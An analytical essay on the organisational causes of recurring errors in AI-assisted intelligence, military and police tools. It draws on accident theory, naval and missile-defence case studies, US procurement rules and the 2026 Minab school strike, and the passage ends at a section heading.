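# Organisational causes of recurrent failures in AI-assisted analysis and decision tools

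## What these tools do and why their errors recur

Intelligence services, armed forces and police forces collect more images, messages and records than their staff can review, so they use software to sort the material, find links in it and draft reports. An AI-assisted analysis tool is software that uses machine learning or a language model to produce output that a person uses to form an assessment or make a decision. The term excludes systems that act with no person in between, because they raise other problems.

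Every such tool makes some errors. A failure is recurrent when the same kind of error appears again after the organisation could have known about it. Some recurrent failures come from a weak model or a careless user, the causes people usually blame. Decades of research on accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine point to organisational causes as well: features of procedures, staffing, incentives, data upkeep or authority that make an error more likely or let it go uncorrected. Agencies keep most of their use of AI secret, so how far this research applies to intelligence and police work is partly a matter of judgement. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) therefore relies on public material, most of it about the United States.

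### Four kinds of tool

Image recognition software labels what is in a picture. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri built a model that looked for surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images of 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China. Speed was the attraction, because the director of the US agency that handles such imagery had estimated that examining the next 20 years of it by hand would take eight million analysts. Blanchard and Taddeo report that the model was as accurate as human analysts, at 90 per cent, and eighty times faster, which means that it also produced errors faster and that someone had to catch them.

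Record-matching software estimates whether two entries refer to the same person, vehicle or telephone. At a border, for instance, it compares a traveller's name and date of birth with a watchlist. Face-matching software does the same with photographs.

Risk scoring software gives a person or event a number that represents likelihood or danger. An agency might score its employees for signs that they are about to leak secrets. Blanchard and Taddeo found that most commentators were pessimistic about predicting anything below the level of whole populations, but an agency usually wants a score to make a decision about one person.

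Language models search, translate, summarise and draft. An analyst with forty foreign-language reports on a port can ask for a one-page summary in English. The characteristic fault of these models is hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) reproduces an exchange in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered that a foot has two eyes. Any reader would spot that error, but a wrong date in an otherwise good summary of forty reports is much harder to spot, and the only sure way to find it is to check the report it came from.

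### One output, from source data to decision

In an invented but ordinary case, a police force copies a national watchlist into its matching tool every night. In March the national agency takes a man off the list. The copying program adds new names but does not carry over deletions, so he stays on the force's copy. In June he arrives at a port and the tool reports a match. An analyst sees a high score and writes that a listed person is entering the country. A supervisor reads the note and approves it, and the duty officer detains the man.

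The tool has identified the right man. The error came in with the data three months earlier, and nobody stopped it at any of the four points where they could have.

| Step | How an error can enter | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Records are old, missing or mislabelled; a sensor is faulty | A named owner who checks the age and completeness of the data |
| Tool | The software relies on an irrelevant feature, hides an ambiguity or keeps running after a fault | A halt or a visible warning when data are stale; a way to refer the case to a person |
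| Analyst | The analyst accepts the result without opening the source, or misreads the score | Verification: a check against a source that does not depend on the tool |
| Supervisor | The supervisor reads only the analyst's note, or counts one source twice | A question about what the finding rests on; a look at some of the originals |
| Decision-maker | The decision-maker takes "probable" for "certain", or reads the finding to suit a plan | Caveats that stay attached to the finding; time to ask |

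The main hazard for analysts is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. In the watchlist case, a telephone call to the national agency would have been an independent check on the tool's output, unlike a second search in the same tool.

Where an error appears is a poor guide to where it began. Chanda and Banerjee sorted the causes of AI failures into 28 factors across input, processing and output, and note that a single fault can surface at any of these stages. Poor input validation may show up as a processing problem and, if nobody resolves it there, as a bad output. Their list includes obsolete data, logic that fails to stop on an error, and systems with no way to consult a human.

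Most official descriptions of intelligence work add a further step, feedback, in which the decision-maker reports how useful the product was. That step determines whether the watchlist error recurs. The duty officer can end the immediate harm by discovering the mistake, apologising and releasing the man. But unless the officer also tells the people who maintain the list, the tool will match the man again on his next trip, and it will keep matching everyone else whose deletion never arrived.

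### The fault in the tool and the cause behind it

In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts that Army investigators found a timing error in the software that made it track incoming missiles less precisely the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without a restart.

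On Ding's reading, the organisational cause of the tool's timing error was the distance between the contractor's programmers and the soldiers who used their product. Installing the patch would have corrected the error, but that distance would have remained and could have caused a different mismatch in a later release.

Disciplining the user has the same weakness. Chanda and Banerjee describe an example from Las Vegas, although it involves a vehicle and not an analysis tool. A driverless shuttle bus stopped too close to a reversing lorry and did not sound its horn, and the lorry scraped it. Police fined the lorry driver on the spot, but the fine did nothing about a company policy that investigators learned of later. The shuttle's operator kept its manual controls locked in a storage compartment during rides, so the attendant on board could neither move the bus nor use the horn, and could only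 shout from inside the closed coach.

The psychologist James Reason made the general argument in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article on medical error. He contrasts a "person approach", which answers mistakes with retraining, warnings, new written procedures and punishment, with a "system approach", which looks for the conditions that provoked them. He prefers the second mainly because mishaps fall into patterns in which the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is on duty. He cites aviation maintenance, where reviewers judged some 90 per cent of quality lapses blameless. Staff who expect punishment also stop reporting near misses, the errors that someone catches before they do harm, and without those reports an organisation cannot find the conditions that keep producing errors. Reason accepts that some acts are reckless, and argues that staff will trust a reporting system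 only if they know which acts are blameworthy.

Replacing the model can fail for a similar reason. Amazon built a tool to rate software engineers' applications and dropped it when it consistently scored women lower. Chanda and Banerjee think the tool probably learned from the records of successful employees, who were overwhelmingly men, and came to favour words more common on men's applications. If they are right, a better model trained on the same records could have learned the same preference. In the watchlist case, better matching would not remove a name that should not be on the list.

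Some errors come from the model, and a newer model fixes them. A rough test for an organisational cause is to imagine a different analyst using a different tool in the same office, with the same data, deadlines and instructions. If the error would probably recur, the cause is organisational.

### Four accounts of organisational failure

Researchers have several theories of why organisations fail, and which one a reviewer chooses affects what the review finds. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the assumptions in an accident model shape how the analysis is done, and therefore its results.

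The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory holds that small faults will sooner or later combine into a large accident in any system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly alters the others, so there is little time to step in. Perrow called these accidents normal because they result from the system's design, although they are rare. Ding gives an example from 1979, when US missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after someone inserted training-tape data at the same moment as a brief circuit failure in a ground station.

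Ding also explains why, on this theory, management cannot easily escape the problem. Tight coupling requires central authority because small mishaps escalate fast, while complexity requires local authority because only people close to the system understand it. An organisation cannot fully have both. Perrow therefore expects accidents to arrive in new combinations and expects little from the usual remedies. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, he describes the industry's new training, improved equipment and design changes as useful but minor.

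Perrow's theory fits the watchlist case badly, because that error is simple, has one cause and repeats. Most recurrent failures look more like this error than like the false alarm of 1979, almost by definition, because an error the organisation could have known about is not an unforeseeable interaction. The theory is strongest on the first occurrence of an odd failure in a tool with many connections to other systems.

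A group of researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan instead studied organisations that do dangerous work and seldom have accidents, such as US Navy nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. They called these high reliability organisations. Staff there expect mistakes, rehearse them and report them. In an emergency, control passes from the hierarchy to whoever knows most. Reason writes that such organisations treat a failure as a sign of a general problem and try to reform the system instead of making a local repair. According to the theory, errors should therefore recur less often wherever people study small errors, and a repeat is evidence that learning has broken down. A police force of this type would respond to the first wrongful match by searching its list for every other entry that should have been deleted.

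In Reason's own model, an organisation places several layers of defence between a hazard and a victim, some technical, some human and some procedural. Every layer has holes, which open, close and shift, and harm occurs when holes in all the layers line up. He distinguishes active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, from latent conditions, which result from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures. The analyst who did not telephone committed an active failure. The copying program that ignored deletions was a latent condition, and so was any quota that left no time for telephone calls. Reason's most useful prediction is that people can find latent conditions before an accident if they look for them.

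The layers of review protect as well as they appear to only if they fail independently. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong. An analyst who catches four in five of the errors lets 200 through, and a supervisor who checks the sources and catches half of those lets 100 through. The escape rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and still pass human review, is then 1 per cent. If the supervisor instead reads only the analyst's note and catches one in twenty of the errors the analyst missed, 190 get through and the escape rate is 1.9 per cent, although two people still sign every report.

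The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem, an idea set out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). An organisation has to keep its work within certain constraints. Each level, from legislators down to operators, enforces constraints on the level below, which requires feedback and an accurate picture of the current state. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, and they can happen even when every component is working. The Mars Polar Lander's legs and software both did what their designers had specified, but the lander crashed because the software read a spurious signal from the deploying legs as a landing and shut off the engines.

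Their organisational example is the contamination of the water supply at Walkerton, Canada, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private companies that took over had no duty to report contamination to the ministries responsible. Officials lost information they needed, and this did not require any individual to be negligent. For the watchlist, the constraint would be that the force must not detain anyone on a record that its owner has withdrawn. The force could still violate this constraint when the analyst, the supervisor and the tool all performed as instructed, if nobody had the task of carrying withdrawals from one list to the other.

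On this view, controls also decay systematically. People adapt their work to save time and money, which weakens defences, but accidents usually take a while to follow, so the changes seem harmless. A related process is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because earlier ones did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan made the phrase known through her study of the Challenger launch. Dulac and colleagues conclude that managers should be able to predict the drift, and perhaps control it, because it follows from ordinary pressures.

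Ding argues that scholars who apply the first two theories to military software begin their analysis too late, after the armed forces have put the system into service. By then the contractor and the procurement office have already made many of the important decisions.

### Can good organisation prevent such accidents?

Perrow and the high reliability researchers disagree about whether organisations can prevent accidents in complex systems. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) grants that governments and companies can always do more through regulation, design and training, but holds that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist because no human effort can make them safe. In an earlier reply to critics, which Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) summarise, he maintained that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high reliability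 practices.

Dulac and colleagues argue that the safe record of aircraft carriers and air traffic control does not refute Perrow, because neither system is complex and tightly coupled in his sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when the ships could delay or divert flights. The same researchers wrote that staff had nearly full technical knowledge of their operations. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not completely resolved. If the well-run organisations are safe partly because someone first made their systems less tightly coupled, their record supports Perrow's diagnosis.

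It does not support Perrow's pessimism, though. According to Dulac and colleagues, he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and he was right that it can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant. Redundant parts can also fail from the same cause. An airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the links between parts, all without adding complexity. They don't need to foresee every cause of an accident to prepare for it, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without its designers knowing every way it might sink.

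The last argument is the most persuasive for analysis tools, because their coupling is largely a matter of choice. An analyst drafting an assessment normally has hours. A manager who cuts that to minutes, or connects the tool's output directly to an alert, tightens the coupling through an administrative decision that a later manager can reverse. Perrow's warning applies most strongly where the enemy sets the pace, as with a Patriot crew that may have about a minute to decide whether to fire.

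High reliability practice also has a limit when applied to intelligence work. Dulac and colleagues note that safety was the main purpose of most of the organisations in those studies, or at least did not compete with other goals. An intelligence service exists to produce intelligence, often by a deadline. If its targets are based on the number of reports and nobody tracks mistakes, staff can reliably meet every target and still pass on errors.

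### Betts, Cooper and Zegart on intelligence failure

Well before machine learning reached intelligence work, the political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978, after Vietnam, that intelligence failures are inevitable and even natural. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) summarises his argument. Betts thought the worst mistakes come less often from collectors or analysts than from the decision-makers who use their work, and that the causes are political and psychological. Evidence is ambiguous and analysts hedge, so leaders can pick whichever part of an assessment suits their policy. Reforms fail to last unless the users of intelligence see a practical benefit. Each remedy also creates a new weakness. If analysts treat every threat as serious, people stop reacting to warnings, and if an agency appoints someone to argue the opposite case, colleagues learn to discount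 the objections because the rules require them. Betts concluded that reform can lower the rate of failure but not end it, and that the only remaining option is to tolerate some disasters.

In *Curing Analytic Pathologies*, a study published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Cooper (2005) blamed intelligence failures on ingrained work habits that reinforce one another within the agencies. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, most official reformers wanted new structures and stronger central authority, but Cooper expected little from either. He used Perrow's term "error-inducing systems" for organisations that cannot recognise or correct their own errors. Analysts had no equivalent of independent replication in science, no real peer review across agencies, and no routine for learning from past cases. Cooper recommended building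 all three. His diagnosis is plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin. According to the study's own foreword, there was no adequate body of case studies of either successes or failures.

In *Implementing Change*, Zegart (2011) gives structure much more weight than Cooper does. Her best illustration comes from Bendor and Hammond, in which nine officers each report whether the terrorist groups they watch are becoming more active.

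| | Groups tied to al-Qaeda | Groups tied to Iran | Groups tied to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | yes | yes | yes |
| Region B | yes | no | no |
| Region C | no | yes | no |

A bureau chief warns the agency's director if at least two of three subordinates are concerned, and the director warns the president if at least two of three bureau chiefs give a warning. If each bureau covers one region, only Region A's chief warns the director, and the president gets no warning. If each bureau covers one type of group, the al-Qaeda and Iran chiefs both warn the director, who warns the president. The nine subordinates' reports are the same in both cases, and nobody has made a mistake or shown bias. Software that groups alerts before applying a threshold will behave the same way, so whoever chooses the grouping is making an analytic decision, perhaps without knowing it.

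The two sides disagree about why the government failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trujillo, following Betts, argues that the failure was one of policy, because two presidents and their advisers knew of the danger from al-Qaeda and the president's daily brief of 6 August 2001 warned of it. Zegart looks at the FBI, which had 56 largely independent field offices. Within seven weeks that summer, its Phoenix office warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending men to American flight schools, its Minneapolis office detained a suspicious flight student, and its New York office began searching for two of the later hijackers. None of the agents on these cases knew of the others. Both accounts can be true, because the government needed both to connect these cases and to be willing to act on them.

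Betts's claim concerns whether failure can be eliminated, and nothing in Cooper or Zegart refutes it. But it does little to excuse an organisation whose tool repeats an error that someone has already found, such as keeping a deleted name on a list. Ambiguous evidence and the psychology of presidents do not explain that kind of error.

Zegart's view of the prospects for lasting repair is closer to Betts's than her diagnosis might suggest. Staff grow attached to routines that once worked, and analysts will not take up a better method unless it helps their careers and those of their managers. Senior officials seldom stay to see a change through. When she wrote, CIA directors had lasted two years on average since the 2001 attacks, and eight people had held the FBI's top counterterrorism post in the same period.

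## Specifying and buying the tool

Many of an organisation's later errors with a tool begin when it writes the specification and signs the contract. It can set the requirements without asking the people who will use the tool, or state the purpose so loosely that no test could show whether the tool meets it. It can also accept terms that give it no logs, no warning when the supplier changes the model and no right to run its own tests. A manager who discovers any of these problems a year later has to pay for a change or teach staff to work around them.

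### Ding's study of military software

The fullest evidence on requirements comes from Ding's *Machine Failing*. The US armed forces have usually bought software by the waterfall model, in which the buyer and contractor agree the requirements, the contractor designs and writes the software, and users have real influence only during the final tests. Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways. Users end up with confusing controls, designers miss hazards that an operator could have told them about, such as Patriot crews leaving their computers running, and users report faults too late for the design to be changed cheaply. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

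To give his explanation a hard test, Ding picked three accidents that other scholars had blamed on complexity or poor crews: the USS Vincennes in 1988, the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 and the USS John S. McCain in 2017. He added the 2021 Kabul airlift because the Air Force had developed its planning software differently. In each case he looked for a known fault that came from the way the software was developed, added no complexity and would have remained however well the crew was trained. Only his theory predicts such a fault. He also asked whether the development process had produced the complexity or the unprepared crews that other scholars blamed.

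### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) established from the ship's data tapes that the aircraft climbed steadily to almost 13,000 feet before the ship fired. In the 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, an operator was reporting that it was descending.

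The captain and his senior officers worked from four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed an aircraft as a symbol with a line for its course and speed. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it from a small console display and compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of climb and descent. Ding quotes him recalling that the Navy's review of the written requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours.

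Another awkward control led to the misidentification. A separate device read transponder signals from aircraft within a small area chosen by the operator. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area did not move with it, and he did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds. Investigators thought the device had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator reported the airliner as an F-14, and nearly everyone in the room accepted this.

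The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a competing explanation for the false report of a descent. In its account, the captain asked about track 4474, the airliner's original number, after the computer had changed the airliner's number to 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy jet. The answer he got, descending at 450 knots, therefore described the jet. The 1988 inquiry ruled out a mix-up of tracks, but on the ground that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Its own timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when that number belonged to something 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. This is consistent with the later account but doesn't prove it. If that account is right, a simple alert when the computer reassigned a number might have prevented the confusion.

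The inquiry found that Aegis "functioned as designed" but recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and make the identification area follow the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary had promised to modify the displays. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page report and none to RCA.

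A better display might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who endorsed the inquiry's findings, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive on its own. The officer who passed the report to the captain had the correct altitude on the console in front of him and did not look at it. The design made the error easy to make and hard to notice, but did not make it inevitable.

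### The John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, traced the ship's touch-screen controls to a labour-saving programme under which as few as three sailors could run a bridge that had sometimes held a dozen. The Navy signed the first contract with Northrop Grumman in 2008. According to Ding, the Navy did not consult its own specialists on designing equipment for human use.

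After months of false alarms, the captain distrusted the system and often ran it in backup mode, which let another station take over the steering without the helmsman's agreement. Shortly after five in the morning, he told one sailor to steer and another to control the speed. During the handover, the steering went to the second sailor along with the speed control, though nobody has established how. The only sign of the change on either man's screen was a small box naming the station in control, in green type slightly larger than that of a typed letter. The helmsman turned the wheel, the ship did not respond, and he called out a loss of steering.

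The handover also unlinked the two propellers. A small tick-box on the screen linked them, and although the second sailor remembered ticking it, the logs indicate that they stayed separate. When he slowed the ship, only the left propeller slowed, which swung the ship left. The captain stared at an indicator that correctly showed the rudders at zero, but he and his deputy kept looking for a steering fault. Two levers at different angles would have been hard to miss. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes accident investigators as saying that an operator can see and feel where a lever is, an advantage the Navy gave up when it replaced levers with a screen.

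The crew could not have looked up the answer either. *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, ProPublica's account of rebuilding the bridge as a computer model, reports that the Navy's manual left out the tick-box and did not fully explain how to split the controls in backup mode. The layout varied from ship to ship because the contractor kept improving it, and the copy of the manual on board was three years out of date.

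In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gave the probable cause as weak Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB also concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. A Navy spokesman told Miller and colleagues that the navigation system had not played a major role, but the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists the system's design among the failures.

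### How far the cases separate the explanations

Ding's evidence is strongest in cases where someone had identified the fault beforehand. Jaffe had asked for the missing indicator more than a decade before the Vincennes fired, and testers had warned that Patriot batteries could mistake aircraft for missiles. Normal accident theory does not explain such faults. Better training, the remedy proposed in high reliability research, could not have supplied the missing indicator.

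The explanations are harder to separate in the McCain case. The crew was tired and poorly trained, and the strait was crowded. Other destroyers had sailed with the same system for years without a major accident, so something about this ship mattered too. High reliability researchers value experienced operators who depart from standard procedure when they see a danger, but Ding notes that the captain's preference for backup mode removed a safeguard.

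The Kabul airlift is the only success among the four. An Air Force software team called Kessel Run had built the planning tool through repeated trials with its users. When a surge of flights overloaded it, the team made a series of repairs in just 12 hours, using feedback from users in the operations centre. The programme that Kessel Run replaced had involved users very little, even ten years after the Air Force set its requirements. Ding grants that this was a single mission, and that nuclear command systems may need requirements fixed in advance.

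Ding's three accidents and one success, all American, cannot show how much the waterfall model raises the risk of accidents. To estimate that, he would also need cases of waterfall software that worked well and user-tested software that failed. He accepts that each accident had several causes, and his theory mostly adds to the older ones by explaining where complex systems and unprepared crews come from. He is also too pessimistic about the replacement for the McCain's system. He saw no evidence that users would shape the redesign, but the Navy had surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and had agreed to bring back physical throttles.

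Ding's remedy is inexpensive for an analysis tool, because a buyer can have four or five analysts try a prototype while the requirements are still a draft. Organisations still skip this step. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) identifies gaps in staff consultation in the Metropolitan Police's trial of Palantir's data software. The National Academies say the US military has limited experience of moving programmes to a newer, more flexible route for buying software.

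### Logs, updates and the right to test

Most US civilian agencies now buy AI under the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which covers contracts put out to tender since the end of September 2025. It urges agencies to test products before buying them, in conditions close to real use, including on their own networks. It also requires a team of officials from several fields. The suggested fields include purchasing, cybersecurity, law and budgeting, but the list omits the tool's eventual users, though agencies may add others to the team. *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Centre Law Group, interprets the federal rules as requiring agencies to write testing rights and later monitoring into their contracts. These rules do not bind the intelligence agencies or cover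 national security systems.

In June 2026 the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, published a more detailed example of contract terms, a draft clause for language models that process government data, and invited comments until 3 August (GSA, 2026). A supplier often resells a model that another company built and runs, so the buyer's contract may not bind the company that decides when the model changes. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the draft would extend its requirements to such companies. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the supplier could either pass the terms on to them or obtain their written assurances.

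According to PilieroMazza's summary, the draft would require suppliers to give notice of routine model updates and of any decline in safety. They would also have to make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new models side by side, for 30 days after a major change and 15 after a minor one. The agency could then run the same cases through both models and compare the results. However, 30 days is not long, and it is of little use to an agency that must first collect the cases.

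The provision on logs is meant to protect data, so the supplier's audit log would track activity without displaying the government's information. Such a log can show that an analyst used the tool at 10.14 but not what the tool wrote. To reconstruct an error, an incident reviewer needs the question, the documents the model used, the full output and the model version. The buyer should store these itself, and the contract should require the supplier to attach a version number to every output.

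### Assistants that arrive inside office software

Organisations acquire some tools without specifying or selecting them. An update or licence renewal can add a general-purpose assistant to a word processor or email program the organisation already uses. Because nobody chose the assistant for analytic work, nobody wrote requirements for that work or tested the assistant against them.

The federal rules can miss a change in how software is used after an agency buys it. The Office of Management and Budget exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor. An agency must consider whether the product is widely sold to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. The draft clause of 2026 has a similar exemption. Both exemptions make sense for a spelling checker. The Office of Management and Budget adds that a word processor used mainly for its AI would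 probably fall under the rules, but an agency makes this assessment when it buys the software. If an analyst with a deadline starts asking the AI assistant about an extremist group six months later, no new purchase prompts the agency to reassess the exemption.

In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police acknowledged that a nonexistent football match cited in the force's intelligence on visiting supporters had come from Microsoft's Copilot. Purchase records do not show how common such use is, because they record only that a force bought office software.

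AI can also enter an agency's work through its contractors. The federal rules do not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use in the course of other work, so an agency that commissions a threat study may receive one that a language model partly wrote. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to consider whether a contract should require suppliers to disclose such use.

Organisations should treat a new use of a tool like a new purchase. Before staff rely on a built-in assistant for an assessment, someone should write down the task, test the assistant on it and set up logging. If nobody has time for that, the administrator can switch the assistant off for the staff concerned. A written ban alone is weaker, particularly where analysts have no approved tool for the same job.

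### The buyer's main choices

A narrow tool, such as one that only finds vehicles in satellite images, is easier to specify and test because the buyer can list what it does. But it can't do other tasks, so an agency that buys one for every task ends up with many contracts and many interfaces to learn. A general language model can handle tasks that nobody foresaw, which also means that nobody can test it on all of them. The flexibility of the McCain's controls created a somewhat similar problem. The Navy later warned its destroyers that being able to steer from four places on the bridge made it easier to lose track of who was steering. A sensible compromise is to buy the general tool but approve it for one task at a time.

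Freezing the model keeps test results valid and lets a reviewer reproduce an error months later, but it also leaves every known fault in place, such as the Patriot's timing error. Frequent updates bring repairs and better performance, but the tool may stop behaving as its users have learned to expect. For most analytic work, it is better to keep one version fixed, test its successor alongside it and then switch, with a faster process for urgent repairs. The instructions have to change on the same day as the software.

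Neither the vendor nor the buyer is a neutral evaluator of the tool. The vendor knows the system best and has the staff to test it, but it wants the sale. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), a review of six weapon systems by the congressional audit office, found contractors' staff monitoring the tests on site. The same auditors found that the Defense Department, the buyer, had often altered approved test plans in ways that made the tests less realistic and favoured the weapon. Still, an agency's own evaluators have the real data and know the real task, which the vendor may lack the clearance to see. The vendor's results are good enough for a shortlist. For the decision itself, the agency needs its own test on cases the vendor has never seen, run by someone whose career does not depend on the purchase.

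### A requirement that can be tested

Suppose an agency's first draft of a requirement reads: "The tool shall provide analysts with fast, accurate summaries of foreign-language reporting." No product could fail this requirement, because it doesn't specify which languages, how fast, what counts as accurate or who decides.

The people to ask are the analysts, who know which errors hurt. In an assessment of a port, an invented date or a missing report does far more harm than clumsy English. They should help to set the thresholds, and the size of the test matters as much as the threshold. A tool that makes no errors in 50 sentences could still have a true error rate of about 6 per cent. With invented but plausible figures, the requirement might become:

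1. From up to 40 reports in Arabic, Persian or Russian, the tool produces an English summary of no more than one page within five minutes, on the agency's own network.
2. Each sentence links to the passage that supports it. The tool lists any report it could not read, and gives both versions where reports conflict.
3. The agency tests the tool on 100 sets of past reports that the supplier has not seen. Two linguists, working separately, check every sentence against the original, and a third settles disagreements.
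4. The tool passes if no more than 1 sentence in 100 makes a claim that its source does not support, and if the summaries contain at least 95 per cent of the facts that analysts marked as essential before the test.
5. The agency keeps every question, source document and output, with the model's version number.
6. The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model and access to both versions, and the agency repeats the test before it accepts the new one.

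## Keeping the tool's data current and connected

A tool can meet every requirement in its contract and still repeat an old error, because the records it uses continue to go out of date after testing. When a building changes use, a court clears a suspect, or a telephone number passes to someone else, the record stays the same until someone corrects it.

The most serious recent example is the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. US target data reportedly still listed the building as part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, although the two had been separate for about ten years. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The satellite images are public, but nearly everything known about the databases and the reviews comes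 from anonymous officials.

Specific counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, records at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. An AP reconstruction published about four months after the strike gives the group's full range as 157 to 168 dead and 95 to 111 injured. By then, Airwars had identified 123 children among the dead, none older than 13. The Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a copy of an early CNN report, gives 182 dead.

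### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the base next door. Human Rights Watch (2026) found from satellite images that a wall was built between February and September 2016 to separate the school from the rest of the compound, and that the school gained its own entrance, without a guard post. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the building and what looks like fresh paint on its walls. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) notes that a Reuters search of Iranian business listings also turned up the school.

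A US official told AP that an American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not spread widely enough among the military and intelligence staffs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. The staff who prepared targets worked from the database, so they did not know that the building was a school. As with the deletion in the watchlist case, the correction did not reach the record that people used.

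Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, according to the Decoder. Old imagery may not be the cause, though most accounts blame it. The New York Times put the imagery at seven years old, which dates it to about 2019, three years after the wall went up. Unless the image was too poor to show a wall and a playground, it already contained the evidence, and a newer one might have made no difference. A better explanation, from Albergotti's sources, is that reviewers who do not compare images from different years have little reason to doubt the label they start with. CNN's sources thought some of the target information was ten years old, which would date it to about when the wall was built. The seven-year figure may refer to the photograph and the ten-year figure to the written entry.

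The probable cause soon became public. On 11 March the New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and may have used outdated data. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the same day that an error in the target list was the likely reason. In a letter of 24 July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) said the school had been on "the lists of verified targets". A "verified" label is of little use without a date and a note of what was verified.

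### MIDB, MARS and the warnings

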